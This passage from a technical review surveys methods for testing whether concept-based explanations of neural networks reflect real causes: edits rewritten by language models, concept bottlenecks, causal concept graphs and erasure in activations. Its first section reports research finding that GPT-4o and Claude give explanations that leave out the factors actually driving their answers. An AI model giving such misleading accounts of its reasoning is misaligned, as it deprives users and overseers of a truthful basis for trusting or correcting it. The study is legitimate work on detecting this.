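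To test this more systematically, the researchers had GPT-4o list the concepts in each question and rewrite the question with one concept removed or, in some cases, swapped between two people. The model under study answered each version 50 times. If P(y) is the probability of answer y to the original question and P′(y) its probability after the edit, the effect is

Σ_y P′(y) · log[P′(y) / P(y)],

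averaged over the edits of that concept. It is 0 if the edits don't change how often the model gives each answer. The researchers define **faithfulness** as the correlation between the concepts' effects and how often the explanations cite them, so 1 is the best possible score. They used 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from medical exams:

| Model | Social bias | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
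| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |

The ranking is uncertain because there are so few questions. On the social questions, the 90% interval is 0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o. On five questions with clear answers, such as who stayed in the car, all three models scored 0.95. This result is a useful check on the method because a model should rely less on stereotypes when the text contains the answer.

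One of the social questions describes a rich man checking an oven and a low-income man asking for help with measurements, and asks who is incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that this couldn't be determined because the men's actions were ambiguous. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, it often chose the man who had asked for help, although the actions hadn't changed. Wealth had an effect of 0.64, but the explanations never mentioned it. They always cited the men's tasks, which had an effect of only 0.03. The researchers infer that GPT-4o's safety training makes it decline to choose when a question mentions social identity, and that its explanations hide this.

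In a medical question about a young woman who had collapsed, her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers (0.32), but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

An explanation can score high and still omit a concept that affected the answer. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on the question about the two men because it always cited the men's tasks, which had an effect of 0.37 on its answers. But wealth had an effect of 0.28, and only 2% of its explanations mentioned it.

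### Checking the edits

All these results depend on the quality of the edits. The researchers behind *Walk the Talk?* consider GPT-4o's edits generally good, but they found examples of several kinds of error:

- GPT-4o removed the word "man" from a description of a patient but left "he" and "his", so the patient's gender was still clear.
- When swapping the races of a Black man and a White woman, it swapped their genders too.
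- It deleted an ultrasound finding from a question that went on to ask about "this adnexal mass", a growth near the womb. The edited question no longer made sense.

The leftover pronouns can hide an effect of gender, and the double swap can make an effect of gender look like one of race. The researchers noticed the double swap and renamed the concept. They had also asked GPT-4o to check whether the questions it had edited were coherent, but they left these checks out of their analysis because it rarely flagged a problem and sometimes raised false alarms.

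Even a perfect edit can mislead if concepts overlap. For one question, GPT-4o listed three concepts: how open-minded two friends were, how dedicated they were to their identity, and how they viewed their sexual orientation. The third largely repeats the first two. If we remove one, the model can still get the information from the others, so each concept may seem unimportant even if together they decide the answer. The researchers suggest editing several concepts at once.

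Human readers can check whether a concept is present in a text. For *LIBERTy*, thirteen people read samples of the generated texts and found 94.2% of the intended concept values, but only 84.7% in the job applications. If GPT-4o leaves an applicant's race out of both texts in a pair, the measured effect will be close to 0 even if the model being tested would use that information.

It's harder to check that nothing else has changed. Suppose a generator was trained on street images in which cars and bicycles usually appear together. When we use it to add a car to images of empty streets, it also adds a bicycle to 30% of them. The classifier that ignores cars will change its label for those images, and we will report an effect of 0.3 for cars. A car detector wouldn't reveal the mistake, because every edit did add a car. To find it, we would have to suspect that the edits also added bicycles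 and run a bicycle detector.

This problem is particularly serious if the generator and the classifier learned from the same data, as in Bjøru and colleagues' experiments. They warn that if two concepts occur together in the data and only one is on the list, the generator may merge them under the listed name. We could then miss that the classifier relies on the unlisted concept, which is the kind of shortcut explanations are supposed to uncover.

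Language models can cause the same problem. GPT-4o rewrote the questions in *Walk the Talk?* and was also one of the models that answered them. Suppose GPT-4o makes an applicant sound more modest when it changes the applicant from a man to a woman, and also rates modest applicants lower. The measured effect of gender will then include the effect of modesty.

GPT-4o wrote all the texts in *LIBERTy* and was also one of the models studied. In one published pair of interviews, the interviewer addresses the male nurse as James, while the female nurse in the counterfactual has no name. *LIBERTy* counts such a difference as part of the true effect, because the writer belongs to the causal model. The reference effects are therefore exact for texts that GPT-4o writes, but the men and women who apply to an employer may write differently from the applicants in GPT-4o's texts.

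Using a different model as the editor helps, and comparing several editors helps more. Agreement between them isn't proof, since models trained on similar text may share the same stereotypes. We can also show people both versions without telling them what the edit was for, and ask them to list every difference they notice. To estimate the effect of differences that people overlook, we can have the editor reword the text without changing any concept. If rewording alone typically changes the model's score by 0.1, a change of 0.1 after an edit to the applicant's gender is not evidence that gender matters.

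## Does changing the concept inside the model measure its effect?

Researchers with access to a model's internal values don't have to edit the input. They can overwrite a number inside the model that stands for the concept and let the model finish its calculation. The photograph doesn't change, so an image generator can't accidentally add a bicycle along with the car. But the experiment measures the effect of changing that number, which may differ from the effect of a car in the photograph.

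### Overwriting a concept score

A concept bottleneck model makes this experiment easy because it computes the label only from its concept scores. If k is the part that turns scores into a label, changing the car score from m to m′ has the effect

k(m′, other scores) − k(m, other scores).

We can calculate this exactly for any image. Nothing confounds the comparison, because we set the score ourselves and use the same image both times.

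However, this is an effect of the score, not of a car. In the one-concept street bottleneck with leakage, overwriting a "car" score of 0.8 with 0.9 changes the label from "no bicycle" to "bicycle", but parking a car in an empty street doesn't change the label.

Even with accurate scores, changing a concept in the input can have a different effect from overwriting its score inside the model. Adding a car to the scene might hide a bicycle and so lower the bicycle score, but overwriting the car score doesn't change the bicycle score.

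Many models have no concept scores to overwrite, so researchers often train a substitute, a second model with concepts built in, to reproduce the original's outputs. Suppose cars and bicycles always appear together in the images, and the original classifier responds only to bicycles. A substitute that responds only to cars will reproduce every label. Overwriting the car score changes the substitute's output, but cars have no effect on the original's output. The problem disappears if the owner replaces the original with the substitute, because the substitute's predictions are then the ones that need explaining.

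### A wrapper with concept vectors

Rountree and colleagues build a network that wraps around a trained model. Its structure is X → Z → M → Ŷ, where Z is the trained model's last hidden layer and M contains the concept vectors. A vector's length, between 0 and 1, represents whether the concept is present, and its direction can represent how the concept appears, such as whether a left turn is sharp or gentle.

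The wrapper is trained to recognise concepts and give the right output, with penalties for violating three conditions. Let k(0) be the output when all concept vectors are zero, and let aⱼ be the change in output when only concept j's vector is switched on.

- **Necessity:** If concept j is absent, replacing its vector with one that is typical of its presence should not change the output.
- **Sufficiency:** The concepts that are present should produce the correct output by themselves, so k(0) + Σ aⱼ = Y, where the sum covers only those concepts.
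- **Independence:** The contributions should simply add up, so k(M) − k(0) = Σ aⱼ, where the sum covers all concepts.

For example, suppose the output for "bicycle" is 0.1 with all vectors at zero, 0.8 with only "wheels" switched on and 0.3 with only "handlebars" switched on. The two concepts contribute 0.7 and 0.2, so the output with both should be 0.1 + 0.7 + 0.2 = 1.0. A fourth, optional penalty requires each concept that is present to contribute at least an equal share, so that the contribution can't all come from one concept.

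The necessity condition is odd as a causal requirement. The absence of a bicycle is a good reason for the label "no bicycle", so switching the bicycle vector on should change that label. The necessity condition penalises this response, while the sufficiency condition rewards it in streets that do have a bicycle. Training has to balance the two penalties, each with a tenth of the weight of the main task. The necessity condition makes more sense when some alternative is always present. In the aircraft experiment, a plane either climbs or dives, so adding "climb" to a dive describes something that can't happen.

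### Which concepts carry the effect?

In that experiment, a simulated aircraft follows another one. Its four concepts form two pairs: the nose points ahead of the leading aircraft ("lead pursuit") or behind it ("lag pursuit"), and the plane climbs or dives. To measure effects, Rountree and colleagues use recorded situations:

1. Take two groups of situations whose labels differ in one respect, such as lead pursuit in a climb and lead pursuit in a dive.
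2. For a given situation, find similar ones in both groups.
3. Build hybrids that take some concept vectors from the climbs and the others from the dives, and compute the output for each hybrid.
4. Credit each vector with the average change in output when it switches from a climb to a dive, over all orders of switching. ("Climb" and "dive" switch together, because their labels differ.)

They then calculate what share of the total effect comes from the concepts that are present. For the aircraft, they measure a concept's effect using only comparisons in which its own label stays the same. The figure for lead pursuit therefore measures how much its vector moves the controls when a climb changes to a dive, not when lead pursuit changes to lag pursuit. A vector that recorded only the presence of lead pursuit would have no effect in this comparison.

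The second task is a driving game in which the road goes straight, left or right, and the third is the classification of bird photographs. For the birds, the researchers set one concept at a time to "absent" and add up the changes in output. The results, averaged over ten training runs, are as follows:

| Task | Wrapper with the extra penalties | Same wrapper without them | Older design |
|---|---|---|---|
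| Aircraft | 94.5% | 88.1% | 50.0% |
| Driving | 89.8% | 87.5% | 33.1% |
| Birds | not tested | 91.3% | 41.6% |

The older design is an earlier wrapper that uses one number per concept in the first two rows, and a concept bottleneck model in the third row. At any time, two of the four aircraft concepts and one of the three driving concepts are present, so the earlier wrapper's 50.0% and 33.1% are what we would expect if the effect were spread evenly over all concepts, whether present or not. Yet this wrapper identified the two pairs of aircraft concepts with 91.2% and 98.2% accuracy, so a model can recognise concepts accurately without basing its output on the ones it recognises.

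Most of the improvement comes from the wrapper's design, not the penalties. The output stage takes a weighted sum of the concept vectors, so a vector of zeros adds nothing. An absent concept's vector is already close to zero, so setting it to exactly zero changes the output very little. The 91.3% for birds is therefore partly a result of this design.

The 41.6% is also weaker evidence against the bottleneck than it seems. A test photograph shows about 7 of the 112 attributes on average, so each present attribute carries roughly 6% of the effect and each absent one about 0.6%. The absent attributes account for more than half of the total because there are so many of them. Their influence isn't necessarily a fault either, since the lack of a black throat can rule out a species.

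Even in the new design, setting a concept's vector to zero does not delete the concept. The weights always add up to 1, and the zeroed vector keeps some weight. Suppose two concepts each have a strength of 3 before the weights are calculated, so each gets a weight of 3/(3 + 3) = 0.5. Zeroing one concept's vector reduces its strength to 1, which raises the other's weight to 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. Part of the resulting change in output therefore comes from the other concept's higher weight.

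On the driving task, the wrapper with 89.8% was much worse at reproducing the recorded actions, with a squared error of 0.042 compared with 0.0015 for the earlier wrapper, though both completed the course. When Rountree and colleagues gave each concept 16 numbers instead of one, the error fell to 0.003, but the share carried by the present concept also fell, to 71.9%.

Errors in the concept labels lower the share more than missing labels do. In a version of the aircraft wrapper that used a larger network to produce the concept vectors, the share was 97.3%. With noise in 10% of the training labels, it dropped to 71.6%, while accuracy on lead and lag pursuit only fell from 96.4% to 96.2%. With correct concept labels for only a tenth of the data, the share was still 93.3%.

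The clearest evidence for the extra penalties comes from adding a placebo, a concept that should have nothing to do with flying. The placebo carried 98.2% of the effect without the penalties and 28.2% with them. In both cases the wrapper recognised the real concepts and controlled the aircraft about as well as before. Presumably the information it needed had travelled through the placebo's vector. Overwriting that vector would have changed the aircraft's course, so the vector did cause the output, even though its name did not describe what it contained.

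Rountree and colleagues' method identifies which vectors the output depends on, but it relies on the labels to link each vector to its concept.

### Adding a causal graph among the concepts

In a standard bottleneck, arrows run from every concept to the label but not between concepts. Correcting the score for "smoker" therefore leaves the score for "bronchitis" unchanged. Several newer designs add arrows between concepts, so that changing one score can change others. The conclusions we can draw from such a change depend largely on where the arrows came from.

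*DiConStruct* trains a substitute for a model that has already been trained. Experts supply the causal graph, or an algorithm infers it from the concept labels and the original model's scores. The only fixed rule is that no arrow can go from the model's score to a concept. The graph can't correct for concepts that nobody listed, and the effects are measured in the substitute, not in the original model.

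One version of the method has a further weakness. To match the original model's score more closely, it uses that score to calculate each concept's weight in a particular case, so the substitute is given the answer it is supposed to reproduce. Suppose the substitute gives "smoker" a probability of 0.88, which is about 2 on the method's logarithmic scale. A weight of 1.47 then reproduces an original score of 0.95 (2.94 on that scale), and a weight of −1.47 reproduces a score of 0.05. The substitute could match any score this way, and smoking would appear to raise the risk in the first case and lower it in the second. The version with fixed weights avoids this.

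*DiConStruct* also calls its measure a total effect, but the method calculates it by changing one concept while keeping its predictions for the other concepts fixed, which by the usual definition gives a direct effect.

In *Causal Concept Graph Models*, Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) let the model learn the graph during training. At first, every concept and the label is a possible cause of every other. Training strengthens or weakens the arrows, removes weak ones and penalises loops. The graph describes how the model makes its predictions, and its arrows may run opposite to causes in the world. Their example is a model that infers smoking from lung cancer and then predicts a heart attack from smoking. Overwriting "lung cancer" in this model changes its value for smoking, although lung cancer does not cause people to smoke.

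This makes the graph well suited to explaining predictions. It also allows a useful test: if a concept affects the label only through another one, fixing the second should block the effect of the first. But every variable in the model, including the label, also receives unnamed information computed from the image, so the image can affect the label without going through the named concepts.

De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, want the graph to match the real world. They object that a standard bottleneck might use both coughing and smoking to predict lung cancer, which could suggest that suppressing a cough lowers the risk of cancer. To build the graph, they first run an algorithm that leaves an arrow's direction open where the data don't determine it. For each open case, they then ask a language model with access to relevant documents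 to choose a direction or remove the connection. They ask ten times and take the most frequent answer.

The model predicts each variable as a weighted sum of its causes in the graph, but a neural network computes new weights for each image. De Felice and colleagues prove that this lets the model approximate any function, whatever the graph. They present this as a strength because the graph doesn't limit accuracy, but it also means that a model with a wrong graph could predict just as well, so good predictions are not evidence that the graph is right. They don't claim to identify the true equations, but say their approximation is enough for reliable interventions. For interventions in the world, this holds only if the graph's arrows are correct.

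| Design | Source of the arrows | What overwriting a concept shows |
|---|---|---|
| *DiConStruct* | Experts, or an algorithm applied to labels and scores | How the substitute responds |
| Dominici and colleagues | Learned together with the model | How the model itself responds |
| De Felice and colleagues | An algorithm and a language model | How the model itself responds, and possibly what would happen in the world |

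### Do the concepts reproduce the output?

If an explanation lists concepts and how much each one matters, we should be able to work out the model's output from the list. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, test this for methods that discover concepts without labels. They multiply each concept's score by its stated importance and add up the results for each class:

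predicted output for class i = Σₖ (importance of concept k for class i) × (score of concept k).

They then compare the model's outputs with these sums for every class. They keep the calculation simple because a reader of the explanation has to be able to follow it. If we need another neural network to get from the concepts to the output, the explanation leaves out that step, which is the difficult part.

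Before testing the methods, they checked the measures of faithfulness. The final layer's weights provide a perfect explanation, which should get worse when the importances are scrambled and worse again when the concepts are scrambled too. One existing measure still gave a perfect result with random importances, because it never used them. Under one version of another measure, the perfect explanation reproduced the model's top label for 9% of images, while a completely random one did so for 97.6%. Only the new measure gave a worse result at each step.

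None of the seven discovery methods reproduced the models' outputs well. The following table shows the error for five of them on a network that recognises objects in photographs. The error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities, so 0 is a perfect match and 1 is complete disagreement.

| Method | Same top label as the model | Error in the probabilities |
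|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.195 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.3% | 0.882 |

Agreement on the top label is a poor guide to how well a method reproduces the model's probabilities. ICE almost always matches the model's label but misplaces more than 60% of the probability. Even the sparse autoencoder misplaces about a fifth. For networks that estimate a person's age from a photograph, the sparse autoencoder's sums were off by 3.67 years on average, compared with 32.6 years for the only other method that Kumar and Ahuja could apply.

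These results concern the final layer, where the model itself computes a weighted sum, and each method could use only five concepts (or groups of directions) per class. The measure doesn't extend to earlier layers. Passing the test also wouldn't prove causation, since the substitute that detects cars instead of bicycles reproduces every label. But if an explanation fails the test, its concepts and importances don't add up to the prediction.

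### Switching off parts of an ordinary network

An ordinary network has no component assigned to a concept such as "car", so to intervene on concepts, researchers first have to find something in the activations that might represent them.

Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018) made an early attempt to measure such effects in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*. They trained autoencoders at three or four layers of an image network to compress the activations into features, with a strong penalty if the rebuilt activations changed the final output. They then ran many images through the network, switching off each feature with a probability of 10%. Because the features were switched off at random, nothing in the image could confound the comparison. They used the results to estimate how each feature affected features in later layers and the output.

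In a network that detects pedestrians, a feature that seemed to respond to a person's outline had an average effect of 0.097 on the output, and one that seemed to respond to feet had an effect of 0.0007. Harradon and colleagues suggest that the visibility of feet may not matter much to the network, but that doesn't quite follow, because other features may also respond to feet. The label "feet" is also only an interpretation, based on the images that activate the feature.

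They used autoencoders partly because activations normally vary together in complicated ways. Changing one directly may create a combination that no image could produce, and the network's response may then be misleading. They expected the autoencoder to preserve the usual patterns. But switching a feature off completely could also produce an unusual combination, and they don't report testing whether it does.

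Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, look for sets of concepts instead of single ones. They use CLIP, a model that represents images and texts in a shared space, in the following way:

1. Write captions that mention a concept, and average CLIP's representations of them to get a direction for the concept.
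2. Learn a linear translation from the classifier's activations to CLIP's space and another one back.
3. Translate an image's activations, erase some concepts, translate the result back and let the classifier finish its calculation.

The researchers search for two kinds of concept sets. A *sufficient* set preserves the label when they erase every other concept on the list. A *contrastive* set changes the label when they erase it and keep the rest. Both must be minimal, with no unnecessary concepts. For some photographs that a classifier correctly labelled "ship", "harbour" alone was sufficient, and for some, erasing "bay" and "countryside" together changed the label.

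Strictly checking that a set of concepts is sufficient requires trying every combination of the other concepts. With a list of 300 concepts, a set containing just one would require 2²⁹⁹ combinations. Canizales and colleagues therefore assume that restoring an erased concept never changes the classifier's prediction from its original label to another, so a single run with all the other concepts erased is enough. They report evidence that supports this assumption for their classifiers.

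The quick check can fail for the model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two features is present. If both are present, the output is 0. It is also 0 if we erase both, so by that check the empty set is sufficient and neither feature matters. But erasing just one changes the output to 1.

### Did only the intended concept change?

Erasing the concept "car" from a network's activations may alter more than that concept. If the predicted label then changes, the change is an effect of everything the erasure did to the activations.

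Suppose a layer has only two numbers, and the classifier outputs "bicycle" if the first is above 0.5. It ignores the second. Because cars usually accompany bicycles, a probe has found that cars correspond to the direction (0.8, 0.6). For one street, the activations are (1, 0.5). The strength of "car" is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1, and we erase it by subtracting 1.1 times the car direction:

(1, 0.5) − 1.1 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.12, −0.16).

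The first number is now below 0.5, so the label changes to "no bicycle". But erasing the car concept also removed most of the bicycle signal, so we can't conclude from this change that the classifier relies on cars.

One of the three erasure methods that Canizales and colleagues use tries to prevent this by preserving the strength of every other concept on the list. If the list includes "bicycle", with the direction (1, 0), the method must produce activations with a bicycle strength of 1 and a car strength of 0. The only solution is (1, −1.33), and the label correctly stays "bicycle". But if nobody listed bicycles, the method gives (0.12, −0.16) as before. Even with bicycles listed, if the second number normally lies between 0 and 1, no photograph produces −1.33. That doesn't affect the label here because this classifier ignores the second number, but it may affect the output of a real network.

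The erasure procedure can change the predicted label even when it erases nothing. Another of the three methods first rebuilds the activations from a small number of concepts. For one type of network, VGG19, this step alone often changed the predicted label, so Canizales and colleagues stopped using the method on that network. If they hadn't checked for this, they could have attributed the changes to whichever concepts they erased next.

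It's also unclear what a strength of zero means. Kumar and Ahuja object that researchers often treat zero as the absence of a concept without showing that it is. In the experiments with CLIP, the strengths are relative to an average and can be negative, so zero is closer to "as usual" than to "absent". Erasing "countryside" from a picture with less countryside than usual therefore moves the activations towards countryside.

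For these reasons, Kumar and Ahuja think measures based on deleting concepts are unreliable. That is fair if the aim is to score how well an explanation matches the network. But the experiments still show that a particular change to the activations had a particular effect. We can make a stronger case that the concept is responsible by showing that similar changes to unrelated directions don't have this effect, that a detector for other concepts gives the same readings as before, and that the new activations resemble those of real images without a car.

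### Several explanations of the same network

Even an intervention that changes only its target may not identify a single internal cause. Suppose a network has two units, A and B, that both switch on for bicycles, and it outputs "bicycle" if either is on. When the image shows an empty street, switching on either unit produces the label. When it shows a street with a bicycle, switching off only one unit leaves the label unchanged. A laboratory that switched on A could conclude that A is the bicycle mechanism, and one that switched on B could conclude that it is B. A third that switched off only A could conclude that A plays no part.

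Joshi and colleagues therefore distinguish three claims: that a component is sufficient to change the behaviour, that it is necessary, and that it is the only such component. They recommend both inserting the component's activity where it is missing and removing it where it is present. In the example, these tests would show that neither unit is necessary, but we would have to switch off both together to discover how the behaviour depends on the pair.

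There can be thousands of alternatives for a single image. Canizales and colleagues searched satellite images of lakes that a VGG19 network had mistaken for pasture, and one version of their search found an average of more than 10,000 minimal sufficient sets per image from a list of 200 concepts. The number of sets also depended on the method of erasure. For images of cars that another network classified correctly, the same search found on average about 1,600, 56 or 167 contrastive sets per image, depending on which of three methods was used. The network and the list of concepts were the same each time, though each search had a time limit.

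There can be many minimal sets without contradiction. If any one of several landmarks is enough to recognise a harbour, each belongs in a different sufficient set. But then we can't present one set as *the* reason for the label. To address this, Canizales and colleagues count which sets recur across many images with the same label. This is a sensible way to shorten the list, but recurring often doesn't make a set more of a cause in any one image.

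The choice of variables is another source of ambiguity. Harradon and colleagues point out that we could insert two layers into a network so that the second exactly undoes the first. These layers wouldn't change the network's output, but the numbers between them could be any reversible mixture of the original ones, such as cars and surplus bicycles instead of cars and bicycles. Intervening on any of these numbers has a definite result, but that result doesn't show which set of variables is right for describing the network.

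### Matching the claim to the experiment

Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers should specify which quantity their experiment measures, which changes to the model it covers, and which other explanations fit the results. They sort claims into three levels: associations, average effects of a change on the prompts tested, and counterfactual claims about a particular response. Evidence for a claim at one level is not enough to support a claim at the next.

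Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers about the inside of models to see how well researchers observe these limits. About half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. In typical cases, researchers wrote that a model "encodes" a concept because a probe predicted it, or called some components "the" circuit after successfully changing them. The count depends on how one reads such wording, and many specialists may use "encodes" to mean only that a probe can recover the concept. Joshi and colleagues accept this and attribute the problem to the field's unsettled vocabulary, not to unreliable findings.

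They are stricter than necessary about some counterfactuals. They say that showing a component was necessary for a particular output requires a causal model that specifies what stays fixed, but a network without randomness is already such a model. We can rerun the prompt with the component switched off and see whether the output changes. It is harder to test whether a concept such as "honesty" or "a car" was necessary, because the network's equations contain no variable with that name.

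Some researchers reply that an intervention doesn't need a correct name if it works. If adding a certain direction to the activations makes a model refuse dangerous requests, it may not matter whether the direction represents refusal, harmfulness or a mixture of the two. Joshi and colleagues answer that what the direction represents matters once conditions change. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that disappear when someone rephrases the question, and probes that fail on new kinds of data. A direction that mixes sentiment with topic will work only while the two are correlated.

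How precise the description must be therefore depends on its use. Joshi and colleagues consider recovering the concepts up to a linear mixture enough for sorting inputs into two classes. Steering a model's behaviour may require only the right group of directions, even if we can't tell the individual concepts in the group apart. Editing a single piece of knowledge, or naming a single concept as the cause of a prediction, requires separating it from everything else.
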